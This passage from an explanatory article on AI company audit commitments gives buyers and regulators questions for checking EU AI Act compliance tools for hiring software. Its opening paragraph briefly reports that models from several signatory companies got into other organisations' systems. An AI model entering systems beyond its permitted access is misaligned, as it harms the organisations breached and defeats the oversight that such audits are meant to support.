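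The commitment is still better than no outside review, especially after models from several of the signatories got into other organisations' systems. The signatories also accept that the measures may one day become law. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, so the terms these six companies agree with their auditors this winter could well become the template for legal requirements. The companies would do the most good by publishing the audit criteria and scope along with each auditor's name.

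### Questions for a buyer or a regulator

A buyer can check in five minutes whether a product uses the current version of the EU AI Act by asking when the high-risk duties start for hiring software, and where the Act sets the conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias. The current answers are 2 December 2027 and Article 4a. A tool that gives 2 August 2026 and Article 10(5) is using the 2024 text. The buyer should also ask who updates the product and how soon after the law changes.

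The buyer should next find out who matched the tests or controls to the law. The vendor should be able to show the full entry for one duty, such as Article 14(4)(b) on automation bias, name the people who wrote it, and say whether a lawyer reviewed it. If a platform maps one control to four laws, the buyer can ask what each law requires that the control doesn't cover.

It also helps to ask the vendor to list what the product does not test. An empty list is a bad sign, because none of the five kinds of offer covers all of Articles 9 to 15 for a system in use. For an audit, the list should include anything the auditor asked to see and didn't get.

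Finally, if the result is wrong, the hiring company may bear most of the financial cost. It remains the provider and has to answer for the system, whatever it buys, and six of the eight questionnaires in the checker study come with a disclaimer. If its contract limits the test firm's liability to a fee of €10,000, and a faulty test leads to a recall that costs €400,000, the company pays the other €390,000. It can negotiate a higher limit and a clause requiring the vendor to tell customers when it finds a fault in its tests. Rejected applicants aren't party to that contract and may never learn of the mistake, so a regulator should ask how the company would find the people affected and reconsider them. The regulator should also ask which other auditors the company approached and why it didn't hire them.
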